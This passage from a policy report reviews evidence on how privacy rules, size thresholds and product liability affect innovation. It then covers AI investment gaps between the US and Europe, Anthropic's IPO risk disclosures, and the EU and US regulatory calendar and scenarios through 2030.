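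Privacy rules may have had larger effects on drug research, which depends on patients' data. A working paper by Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao, described in the UCLA Anderson Review, compared drug companies by how much research they did in Europe before the GDPR. Those that had done the most ran about 18% fewer mid-stage clinical trials afterwards. *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* reports that pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies had cut research spending by about 39% four years after stricter privacy laws took effect. That cut seems too large for privacy rules alone to explain. The data run from 2013 to 2023 and include the pandemic, which disrupted drug research everywhere.

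The results on AI in Martin and von Grafenstein's review are mixed. EU firms' AI patents fell slightly, by 1.1%, after 2018. A study of only 11 large US financial companies found that those with more European business invested more in AI, possibly because the GDPR had forced them to organize their data.

### Rules that start at a certain size

Many French labour rules apply once a company has 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of firms that innovated dropped sharply just below this threshold. When demand for their products rose, firms just below it also increased their innovation less than others did. A successful new product would have made them grow and brought them under the extra rules.

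In the working paper, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. This figure depends on an economic model as well as the observed drop, so it is less certain than the drop. The loss was limited to incremental innovation. A company whose minor improvement would take it from 49 employees to 52 might decide that the growth isn't worth the additional rules, while one with a breakthrough expects to grow far beyond 50 and will accept them.

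The heaviest duties in the US frontier laws also depend on size, applying only to developers with revenue above $500 million. If those duties cost $5 million a year, a developer that expects its revenue to rise from $490 million to $1 billion would hardly notice, but one that expects to reach only $502 million might prefer to stay below the threshold. Leading AI companies have grown so fast that the threshold is unlikely to hold them back, but it could matter to a specialised developer with steady sales.

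Compute thresholds are easier to avoid. A developer can stop training just short of the EU's 10^25 operations and improve the model in other ways, such as by letting it reason longer when it answers. If developers were doing this, unusually many models would fall just below the threshold, as French firms cluster just below 50 employees. Outsiders would struggle to see this pattern because they often have to estimate training compute.

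Removing the threshold would create a different problem, because small firms would also have to comply. The GDPR applies to firms of all sizes, and the venture studies found its largest effects among the youngest firms.

### How liability can increase innovation

A company that pays for injuries has a reason to invent products that cause fewer of them. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (2023) gives examples such as syringes with retractable needles, which prevent accidental injuries, and hip implants that shed fewer particles.

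Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied how liability costs affected research spending and new products among US manufacturers from 1980 to 1984. They found that at the average level of expected liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to a firm's size by 15%. Low to moderate levels also led to more new products, but at very high levels the effect turned negative. They compared manufacturers with different liability costs, and firms that make riskier products may also spend more on research for other reasons. The 15% estimate is therefore less reliable than one based on a sudden change in the law.

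Changes in US state laws offer a test of whether liability discourages innovation. Many states capped the damages that patients could win for pain and suffering, which reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that the caps led to fewer new medical devices, whereas they should have led to more if liability mainly discouraged innovation. A draft of the paper put the reduction in medical instrument patents at roughly 14%, and Galasso and Luo's summary for the Cato Institute gives the period as 1985 to 2005.

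The proposed explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy safer instruments, so the caps reduced demand for these instruments and inventors had less to gain from developing them. The effect was strongest in fields where doctors were most likely to face a claim, which supports this explanation. But the study assigns each patent to the inventor's home state. Because companies sell devices nationwide, another state's law may have influenced the invention. The number of the very best patents did not change.

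The doctors in this study used the products but did not make them. By the same logic, a hospital that remains liable for an AI tool's mistakes has a reason to pay more for a safer one. A law that shielded hospitals from liability could weaken developers' incentive to improve their models, even if it left the developers' liability unchanged.

### How liability can drive suppliers out

Liability can lead a supplier to stop selling to an industry if it earns little there, as happened with medical implants. The chemical company DuPont had sold a small firm the Teflon for its jaw implants, a few cents' worth in each. When the implants failed and the firm went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of the cases, but it spent far more on its defence than it had earned from the material, and it stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

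Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, studied the surge in liability for suppliers of implant materials by comparing the change in implant innovation with the change in technologies that the lawsuits did not affect. Implant innovation fell sharply, while suppliers' patents on the polymers themselves showed no significant change. The harm appeared among device makers, which could no longer easily buy their materials. A weakness of the study is that patients and doctors may also have lost confidence in implants for reasons unrelated to supply. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from such lawsuits.

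Lawsuits against device makers themselves have had a more limited effect. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) found that both the sued companies and their competitors launched fewer new devices of the type at issue, but it found no decline in launches of other devices or in the companies' patents. Firms apparently kept doing research but became more cautious about what they sold. However, lawsuits often follow news of a dangerous product, and that news alone could reduce launches.

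Product liability suits drove two of the three American manufacturers of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough out of the market, according to the US Supreme Court's account in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). The vaccine's makers faced nine such suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. The remaining manufacturer, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 led to shortages.

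Congress responded in 1986 by creating a compensation programme, now funded by a small tax on each dose. Families do not have to prove that a manufacturer was careless, but they must apply to the programme before suing one. Companies later introduced several new childhood vaccines. It is hard to tell how much the programme contributed, because there is no good comparison group, and better biotechnology and official recommendations to vaccinate also made the market more attractive.

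Manufacturers of small aircraft also blamed lawsuits for their decline. US shipments of private and business aircraft fell from about 17,800 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, and Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most suits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna then resumed production, and US shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000. That was less than a sixth of the 1978 figure, so liability cannot have been the only problem. Recessions, fuel prices and a large supply of used planes had also reduced demand.

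The aircraft law led to one of the few studies that measured harm as well as cost. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the probability of an accident fell by about 14% when planes passed the 18-year limit. Owners and pilots who could no longer sue the manufacturer flew less at night, retired old planes and took more precautions. Pilots know the risks and can act on them, but a patient who asks a chatbot about medication usually cannot judge the answer, and if hackers use someone else's AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital has no say in how the model works.

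Liability seems to improve products when companies can reduce the danger themselves and earn enough from the product to cover the remaining claims. Suppliers seem to leave when either condition is missing. A syringe maker can redesign the needle, but DuPont could not redesign the jaw implant and earned almost nothing from it. Lederle sold a useful vaccine but faced claims far larger than its sales.

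A frontier developer is more like the syringe maker, because it can change its model and earns large revenues from its main products. The comparison fits less well when the developer sells access to a small business. Suppose a health app pays a developer €20,000 a year and a single injury claim could cost the developer €2 million. One lost case would cost as much as the app pays in 100 years. The developer might make its model safer for medical questions, but it might also raise its price or refuse to supply health apps.

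### How far the results apply to frontier AI

The GDPR studies cover thousands of start-ups and millions of apps, while only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. A 26% shortfall in venture deals therefore does not mean 26% fewer frontier models. GovAI's count of delayed and withheld models is better evidence of the effect on frontier AI. With so few developers, one company's decision to leave a market matters more, as it did with vaccines. Frontier developers have much less reason to leave than vaccine makers did, because AI models are central to their business, whereas a drug company could drop one vaccine and keep selling other medicines.

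Fixed costs also matter less to frontier developers, because compliance is likely to be a small share of what they invest in a model. The GDPR results are more relevant to companies that build high-risk products on these models. A small maker of hiring tools that has to pay for a quality management system is in much the same position as a start-up facing the GDPR in 2018. If investors react as they did then, the AI Act's high-risk rules will affect young European firms more than they affect model developers.

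AI products change much faster than products in the other industries. The GDPR's effect on venture deals was largest in the first six months. A start-up can survive a six-month delay, but that could be most of the time before a frontier model is replaced. Fast replacement also limits some kinds of liability, because a developer that runs its own models can withdraw old ones, whereas aircraft makers faced claims over planes they had sold decades earlier. A developer that publishes a model's weights is closer to the aircraft makers' position, because it can't withdraw the copies that others are still using.

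Global markets make the effects of any AI rule hard to measure. Janßen and her colleagues could not find a country unaffected by the GDPR, and researchers studying the AI Act will have the same difficulty. If a developer tests one model to EU standards and sells it everywhere, the cost falls on all its markets and won't show up in a comparison of Europe with the US. If the developer launches in the US before Europe, the comparison will show the delay but not any safety improvement shared by both regions.

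The earlier cases help least in judging how much harm frontier AI could do. Suits over devices, vaccines and small planes each concern injuries to one person or a few people. They are a reasonable guide to the chatbot cases now in US courts, but not to the catastrophes that the state frontier laws address. The US vaccine programme has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988, and a single AI disaster could cost more.

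Most of these studies also count the deals, apps and patents lost because of the rules but leave out the harm the rules prevented, which data on deals or patents cannot show. For catastrophic risks, including that harm could reverse the conclusion. For example, a rule that cost €1 billion a year in lost products would be worth having if it cut the yearly chance of a €200 billion disaster by more than half a percentage point.

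## Do AI rules show up in AI investment?

Private investment in AI more than doubled in the US in 2025 but grew by 7% in Europe. AI rules may explain part of the difference, but no study appears to have measured how much they have changed funding, hiring or where companies locate. Europe was far behind before the AI Act, and its capital markets and mix of industries probably matter more than the rules.

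### How much money is going into AI

| Region | Private AI investment in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | +160% |
| Europe | $20.9 billion | +7% |
| China | $12.4 billion | +32% |
| World | $344.7 billion | +128% |

These figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by HAI, an institute at Stanford University. The figure for Europe seems to include the UK, which received $5.9 billion, so the EU received at most $15 billion, or about 5% of the US total.

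Very large deals make up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, nearly twice what all of Europe's AI companies received that year. The paper also found that AI venture investment in the EU was no higher in 2025 than in 2021.

The totals exclude listed companies, according to Our World in Data, so they omit most spending on data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By October 2026 their plans for the year totalled as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Adding this spending to the private investment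 would count some money twice, because AI start-ups spend much of what they raise on renting computing power from these companies.

### What happened after each legal event

| Event | What followed | Why this proves little |
|---|---|---|
| The EU adopted the AI Act, May 2024 | Private AI investment in Europe rose by 7% in 2025 | Investors had known the main terms since December 2023 |
| California's governor signed SB 53, September 2025 | The four largest spenders planned up to 80% more capital spending for 2026 | Demand for computing power was already growing fast |
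| The president ordered voluntary testing, and the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter | The restrictions lasted only 18 days |
| The AI Office gained its enforcement powers, August 2026 | Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October | Full-year investment figures for 2026 do not exist yet |

Investment rose after most of these events, but that does not show that the rules were harmless, because it might have risen more without them. If European AI investment would have grown by 20% in 2025 without the AI Act, growth of 7% would mean that the Act reduced investment by about $2.5 billion.

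Whether EU rules appear to reduce patenting depends on the comparison and on which patents are counted. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compared patent applications before and after several EU laws. After the GDPR took effect, applications for privacy technology rose by 23% in the EU and 47% in the US. For patents with strong international links, which tend to be more valuable, the EU was ahead, with growth of 71% against 44%.

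A fall or slowdown that follows a new rule or proposal may also have other causes. Worldwide private AI investment fell by 22% in 2022, the year after the Commission proposed the AI Act, but that year's rising interest rates are a much more likely cause of a worldwide fall than a European proposal. Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after the June restrictions, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to stronger competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of several Anthropic models.

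The date of a law's adoption is also a poor test of its effect on investment because investors act on what they expect. According to Digital Policy Alert, negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act on December 9, 2023, more than five months before the Council's final vote, so investors learned little new from the vote itself.

### Studies that try to isolate the effect

An event study avoids part of this problem by looking at share prices over a few days around a piece of news. It compares each share's return with the return expected from the rest of the market's movement. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, applies this method to the Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021. Companies that combined a large EU business with fast AI hiring had higher returns than others. The effect was stronger for high-risk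 AI and for companies with earlier compliance experience, and company size and lobbying did not explain it.

The paper's explanation is that experience with EU rules became an asset. This fits the finding that fixed compliance costs favour large, established companies. But the paper compares companies with each other, so it doesn't show whether the proposal raised or lowered the value of AI companies as a whole. The comparison also leaves out start-ups, which have no share price, and the duties for general-purpose models, which were not yet in the 2021 proposal.

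Tomić and Dragičević also looked for an effect of the AI Act on patents. EU applications for core AI technology in 2021 were 98% above their average for 2016 to 2020, compared with 79% in the US. They compared the EU with a weighted mix of the US, the UK, South Korea and Switzerland whose patenting had followed a similar path before the Act was proposed. The EU did slightly better than this mix, but differences of that size often appeared when they ran the same test on countries without such a law. The data cover only one year after the proposal, and many of the inventions must have been under way before it.

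Yearly data may be too coarse for this kind of work. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* tested for changes after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a far bigger event for the industry than any AI law. In three of its four comparisons, the groups were already following different trends before the release, so later differences could not be attributed to ChatGPT.

Bertomeu and colleagues' study of Italy's ChatGPT suspension is the share-price study that comes closest to examining an AI restriction. It measured the effect of suddenly losing a product under privacy law, so it is a poor guide to laws that leave products on sale.

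### Why Europe attracts less AI investment

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the best-known account of Europe's lag in a 2024 report to the Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*. He named regulation as one of the main causes, arguing that compliance diverts money from research. He also blamed fragmented markets, scarce finance and energy prices. Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, warns that capital and talent could move elsewhere if only Europe adopts strict rules.

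Tomić and Dragičević dispute the emphasis on regulation. They used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate what explains the gap between the EU and the US in research and development (R&D) spending as a share of the economy.

| Factor | Share of the gap it explains | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% | 43% to 59% |
| Fewer high-tech industries | 48% | 40% to 57% |
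| Public research spending | 34% | 26% to 42% |
| Less venture capital | 12% | 6% to 18% |
| Market size and integration | 8% | 2% to 14% |
| Regulation | 2% | −4% to 10% |

The factors' shares of the gap add up to more than 100% because the factors overlap. The 2% for regulation is also less conclusive than it looks, because it relies on an OECD index that mostly measures barriers to competition, such as state ownership and the difficulty of starting a business, rather than privacy or AI rules. Regulation can also work through the other factors. For example, if national company and insolvency laws keep capital markets apart, the damage appears in the table under fragmentation.

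The same paper also reports that EU business R&D in digital services stayed at 15% to 18% of the American level from 2010 to 2022, with no visible change when the GDPR took effect. This supports the critics of Draghi's emphasis, because the gap existed before the law, which did not noticeably widen it.

The size of the investment gap also suggests that AI rules are not the main reason Europe trails the US, though they could still cost it billions of dollars. If rules had cut European AI investment by 26%, the same proportion as the estimated shortfall in venture deals after the GDPR, Europe would have received about $28 billion in 2025 without them, still only a tenth of the US total.

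Energy and computing capacity matter most for where companies build data centres. Draghi's report put electricity prices for EU companies at two to three times those in the US. In November 2025 Google announced $6.4 billion of investment in German cloud infrastructure over four years, and $40 billion in Texas through 2027. But a European start-up can rent computing power in Texas, so expensive electricity at home is a weaker explanation for why it attracts less funding.

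It is less clear how much talent Europe is losing. Tomić and Dragičević found that in 2022, European companies applied for about 98 AI patents on work done in the US, while American companies applied for about 77 on work done in the EU. They conclude that the flow is towards Europe. But patents record where inventors live, so a French researcher who has moved to California is counted as a US inventor, and that is the kind of loss Draghi had in mind. Stanford HAI provides more direct evidence. It reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen by 89% since the 2010s, though this does not reverse earlier departures.

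Public spending has not closed the AI investment gap between Europe and the US. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts in Europe from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion in the UK. The US figure is $20.4 billion, but it also includes grants.

The IMF's *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2026) lists regulation alongside fragmented services, scarce finance and rigid labour markets as limits on what Europe gains from AI. An earlier simulation, *AI and Productivity in Europe* (2025), found that rules on occupations, AI safety and privacy together could reduce the productivity gains by more than 30%. This estimate assumes that the rules halve the affected work's exposure to AI, but the simulation does not test whether they are that restrictive.

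### What Anthropic tells investors

US law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose its main risks, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. Companies therefore tend to list every risk they can think of, so a warning does not mean that the company expects the event. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks.

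Many of the political risks concern how officials use powers they already have. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's warning that its public positions on AI safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or visa decisions. The company also lists an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the White House's framework for models before release, and a possible return of the export controls. These risks are harder to plan for than a published rule because the company cannot remove them by complying.

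The filing warns that the dispute with the Pentagon could also lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan). The Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic is most uncertain about its liability for agents, which can work for days with deep access to a customer's systems and might delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. It told investors that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over agents' actions, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The law is also unsettled on whether an agent's action counts as a product or a service, and on when it binds the business that uses the agent. If the caps fail,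 Anthropic would bear losses that it thought its customers had accepted.

So far these risks have not stopped Anthropic from raising money. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised about $141 billion, still has $131 billion, and has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. It reported a loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026 because an accounting rule required it to revalue its debts to investors as its shares rose, but its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion. Investors may still have paid less for their shares because of the legal risks, but outsiders cannot tell how much less.

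Risk disclosures also don't reliably predict what a company will do. Mowshowitz read the filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow development unless the whole industry did, but five weeks later Anthropic delayed its next training run on its own.

### What businesses say in surveys

Surveys suggest larger effects than the investment data do, but the best-known ones come from groups that want lighter rules. The App Association's survey of launch delays covered more than 1,000 technology firms. An opinion piece from the FII Institute, a Saudi-backed foundation that runs investment conferences, gives what are probably further results from that survey. A third of developers in the EU and UK had removed features to comply, and 60% reported delayed access to frontier models. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of the association's funding came from Apple, which has its own dispute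 with EU regulators.

The answer about delayed access can be consistent with GovAI's finding that only 11% of language model releases reached the EU late or not at all, because a firm that waited once for one important model could answer yes. The survey therefore shows how many firms have experienced a delay, but not how often delays happen or what they cost.

The FII Institute piece also cites a study in which nearly a third of EU AI start-ups thought their products fell under the high-risk rules, while the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be covered. If the start-ups are right, the AI Act will cost more than the Commission assumed. If they are wrong, some are spending money or holding back products because of rules that do not apply to them, and clearer guidance would help more than weaker rules.

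Europe looks better on business use of AI than on investment. In the surveys that Stanford HAI reports for 2025, 70% of organisations used generative AI in at least one part of their business, and use grew fastest in China and Europe. European companies can adopt American models quickly while European developers struggle to raise money, so a law that discourages local start-ups might barely show up in figures on AI use.

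## Which dates and decisions come next, to 2030?

Most of the EU's dates up to 2030 are already set in law, while the main US decisions have not been made. The Congress that meets from January 3, 2027 is more likely than the one before it to pass a safety law for frontier models, but President Trump could veto it, and California may act first. In the EU, the Commission has yet to decide a case against a model provider, and companies may press for another delay to the high-risk rules.

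### Calendar

Most of the AI Act dates below appear in the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The review dates come from Article 112 of the Act as adopted in 2024. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports the White House deadline. "Fixed" means a law sets the date, though legislators can still change it, as they did in July 2026.

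| Date | Rule | Who is bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2026 | EU ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images; marking duty for older systems | Mainly providers of AI systems | In force |
| December 9, 2026 | EU product liability for software and AI | Makers of products sold from that date | Fixed, but some countries are late |
| December 31, 2026 | Hiring of outside safety auditors | Frontier developers | White House deadline, not a statute |
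| January 1, 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and the first duties under Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Fixed |
| January 1, 2027 | Colorado's SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools for important decisions | Fixed |
| 2027 at the earliest | California safety standards and shutdown orders | AI developers | Proposed |
| 2027 at the earliest | Federal frontier safety law | Frontier developers | Proposed |
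| August 2, 2027 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 | Their providers | Fixed |
| August 2, 2027 | At least one supervised test environment (sandbox) per country | EU member states | Fixed |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring | Providers and deployers | Fixed |
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois safety frameworks and yearly audits | Large frontier developers | Fixed |
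| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products; similar rules for machinery | Mainly manufacturers | Fixed, but the machinery rules are unwritten |
| August 2, 2028 | Reports on the AI Act's scope, its supervision and the AI Office | European Commission | Fixed |
| August 2, 2029 | First full review of the AI Act | European Commission | Fixed |
| August 2, 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems meant for public authorities | Providers and deployers | Fixed |
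| December 9, 2030 | First review of the Product Liability Directive | European Commission | Fixed |
| December 31, 2030 | AI Act rules for AI in certain large EU databases | Operators of those databases and their suppliers | Fixed |

The Commission must also consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. A review can lead to a proposal but does not itself change the law. The AI Omnibus took eight months to pass and the original Act took three years, so a thorough rewrite after the 2029 review might not become law until 2032.

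### What the new US Congress can pass

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted to override.

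Unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors must introduce them again. In October some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill before then (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). That now looks unlikely. Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and the Senate talks led by Thune and Klobuchar seemed far from a deal.

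Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR is the strictest because developers would need approval before every release of an advanced model.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), the November revision instead sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help.

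Democrats agree on acting quickly but not on what to pass. Some would start by extending California's and New York's disclosure rules nationwide, others want independent audits, and progressives around Bernie Sanders favour moratoriums and protection for workers. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) quote a party insider who describes "various tribes warring in the dark". They think laws making developers liable for harm could also be considered.

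Senators are also debating whether a select committee should handle AI. In September, Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan one (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego wants such a committee to cover national security, jobs, children, privacy and energy, according to his office. John Hickenlooper raised the idea again on November 19 in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader. He also asked for a "day-one plan" and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

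A select committee could bring together work that is now spread across several committees. But the Senate would first have to create and staff it, and existing committees may not want to give up their bills. Maria Cantwell of the Commerce Committee, for example, already has her own framework. Hickenlooper responds that the new committee would complement the others. If it were limited to holding hearings, Commerce could keep writing the main bill and the dispute need not delay a law.

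Investigations will probably come before legislation, because a congressional committee can issue subpoenas without the president's consent. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists lawmakers' plans to question AI companies and examine their ties to the White House.

### Whether the president would sign

Trump does not appear to have said whether he would sign any of the three bills. In September he responded to calls for federal legislation by alleging a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump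 warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

These statements suggest that Trump would resist MONITOR's licences but might accept a modest disclosure law. But his administration has already held back models before release, and its Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, has given developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors. He may object less to strict control than to Congress deciding how he must use it.

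Congress could make a veto harder by attaching AI rules to a defence or spending bill that the president wants. A bill also becomes law without his signature if he neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session.

### New state laws in 2027

California's proposals are the most advanced. On November 18, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. They would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its own successors. In some respects, these powers go further than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

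Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Wolffe (2026) reported in early December, in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, that Newsom also plans an executive order to help agencies apply new AI rules faster once they pass. New penalties for developers would still need a statute. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, so a bill passed in 2027 would bind developers from 2028 unless two thirds of legislators voted to start it at once.

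Courts could impose changes sooner. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October over alleged harm to minors, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

### First decisions or another delay in the EU

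An AI Act case against OpenAI or Anthropic might take roughly one to two years, judging by the Commission's record under other digital laws. The Commission fined Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025, 13 months after opening its investigations. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, against X in December 2025, took almost two years. If the Commission opened an AI Act case in January 2027, a fine at the same pace would come between February 2028 and early 2029.

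Commitments can come much faster. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU, and the Commission made the withdrawal binding 105 days after opening the case. An AI developer could similarly promise stronger isolation for its tests. The first visible effect on a model may therefore be a negotiated change in 2027, well before any fine. An interim measure could come even sooner.

The Commission would have to propose a second postponement of the high-risk rules by about the end of March 2027 for it to take effect before the December deadline. This assumes the same 247 days that the AI Omnibus took from proposal to publication. The most likely reason for another delay is that technical standards are missing.

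Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's high-risk requirements, wants more than extra time and calls the AI Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. But others complain that the Commission enforces the Act too slowly and with too few resources, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The two groups are mostly concerned with different rules, so the EU could soften the duties for hiring tools while enforcing those for frontier models more strictly.

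### Talks on an international agreement

The EU is pursuing a global pact on AI safety through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. It has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, which the civil society groups behind November's open letter want the EU to support, according to Uuk.

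The main obstacle to an international agreement is the US government, which opposes international regulation because it might hold back innovation. After the midterm elections, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opportunity but would take time. Congress cannot conclude an agreement without the president, though it can press for one. Cantwell and 16 other senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping, on frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. None of these efforts has a date for new duties on developers, and an agreement before 2028 would probably begin with monitoring or sharing information about incidents.

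### What forecasters expect

Hashim (2026) made the boldest dated forecast the day after the midterms. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, he expected a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. His reasons were the size of the Democratic majorities, Republicans' greater willingness to defy Trump, and weaker opposition from AI companies. On November 20, he called the prospects for federal legislation within a few months "grim" but "far from zero", and thought the states were more likely to act.

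Other forecasts are more cautious. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, December 7, 2026).

None of these forecasts gives a probability for a federal law, and all are too recent to have a track record. Earlier events are a reason to treat them with caution. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a lack of consensus in mid-September, and Congress had still passed no frontier law by early December. Hashim's forecast also assumes that Trump will soften his opposition, but he restated it two weeks later.

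A serious incident could overturn all of these forecasts. The statistician Nate Silver predicted, with "medium confidence", that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would rapidly change what is politically possible. AI could also advance faster than the rules are introduced. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one third on the current path. Superintelligence that soon would probably arrive before most of the rules due in 2028.

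### Three scenarios for 2028

The scenarios differ in the US but are much the same in the EU. By 2028 a developer must meet the AI Act's duties for all its general-purpose models on the EU market, including older ones. Any hiring tool it sells there also falls under the high-risk rules, unless the EU delays them again.

If Congress sets a federal floor, a developer would have to satisfy the new Commerce regulator and any state with stricter rules. It could reuse most of its test results for Commerce, California and the AI Office. But Commerce and the Commission could each stop a model, and so could California if it adopts Newsom's proposals, so the developer would have to plan each launch around the slowest regulator. Under MONITOR, it could not release a model in the US without approval. The EU has no such step, so Europeans, who usually get models later, might get one first. Even if Congress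 acts early and passes a law in spring 2027, the law would apply fully only in spring 2028 if it kept the one-year delay in the July FRONTIER Act.

Federal preemption would let the developer write one US framework and report incidents to one federal office. It could drop Illinois's audit unless the federal law also required one. It would still face lawsuits under state tort law, and probably state rules protecting children. The savings would be modest if state laws still overlapped as they do today, but much larger if California had begun to set its own standards and order shutdowns. The savings might also be temporary. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the three-year limit in the June draft. With that limit, a law passed in mid-2027 would let state rules return in mid-2030.

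Preemption looks the least likely of the three. None of the leading bills would preempt stronger state laws, and in July 2025 a Republican-led Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules. Congress could still add preemption to get Trump's signature.

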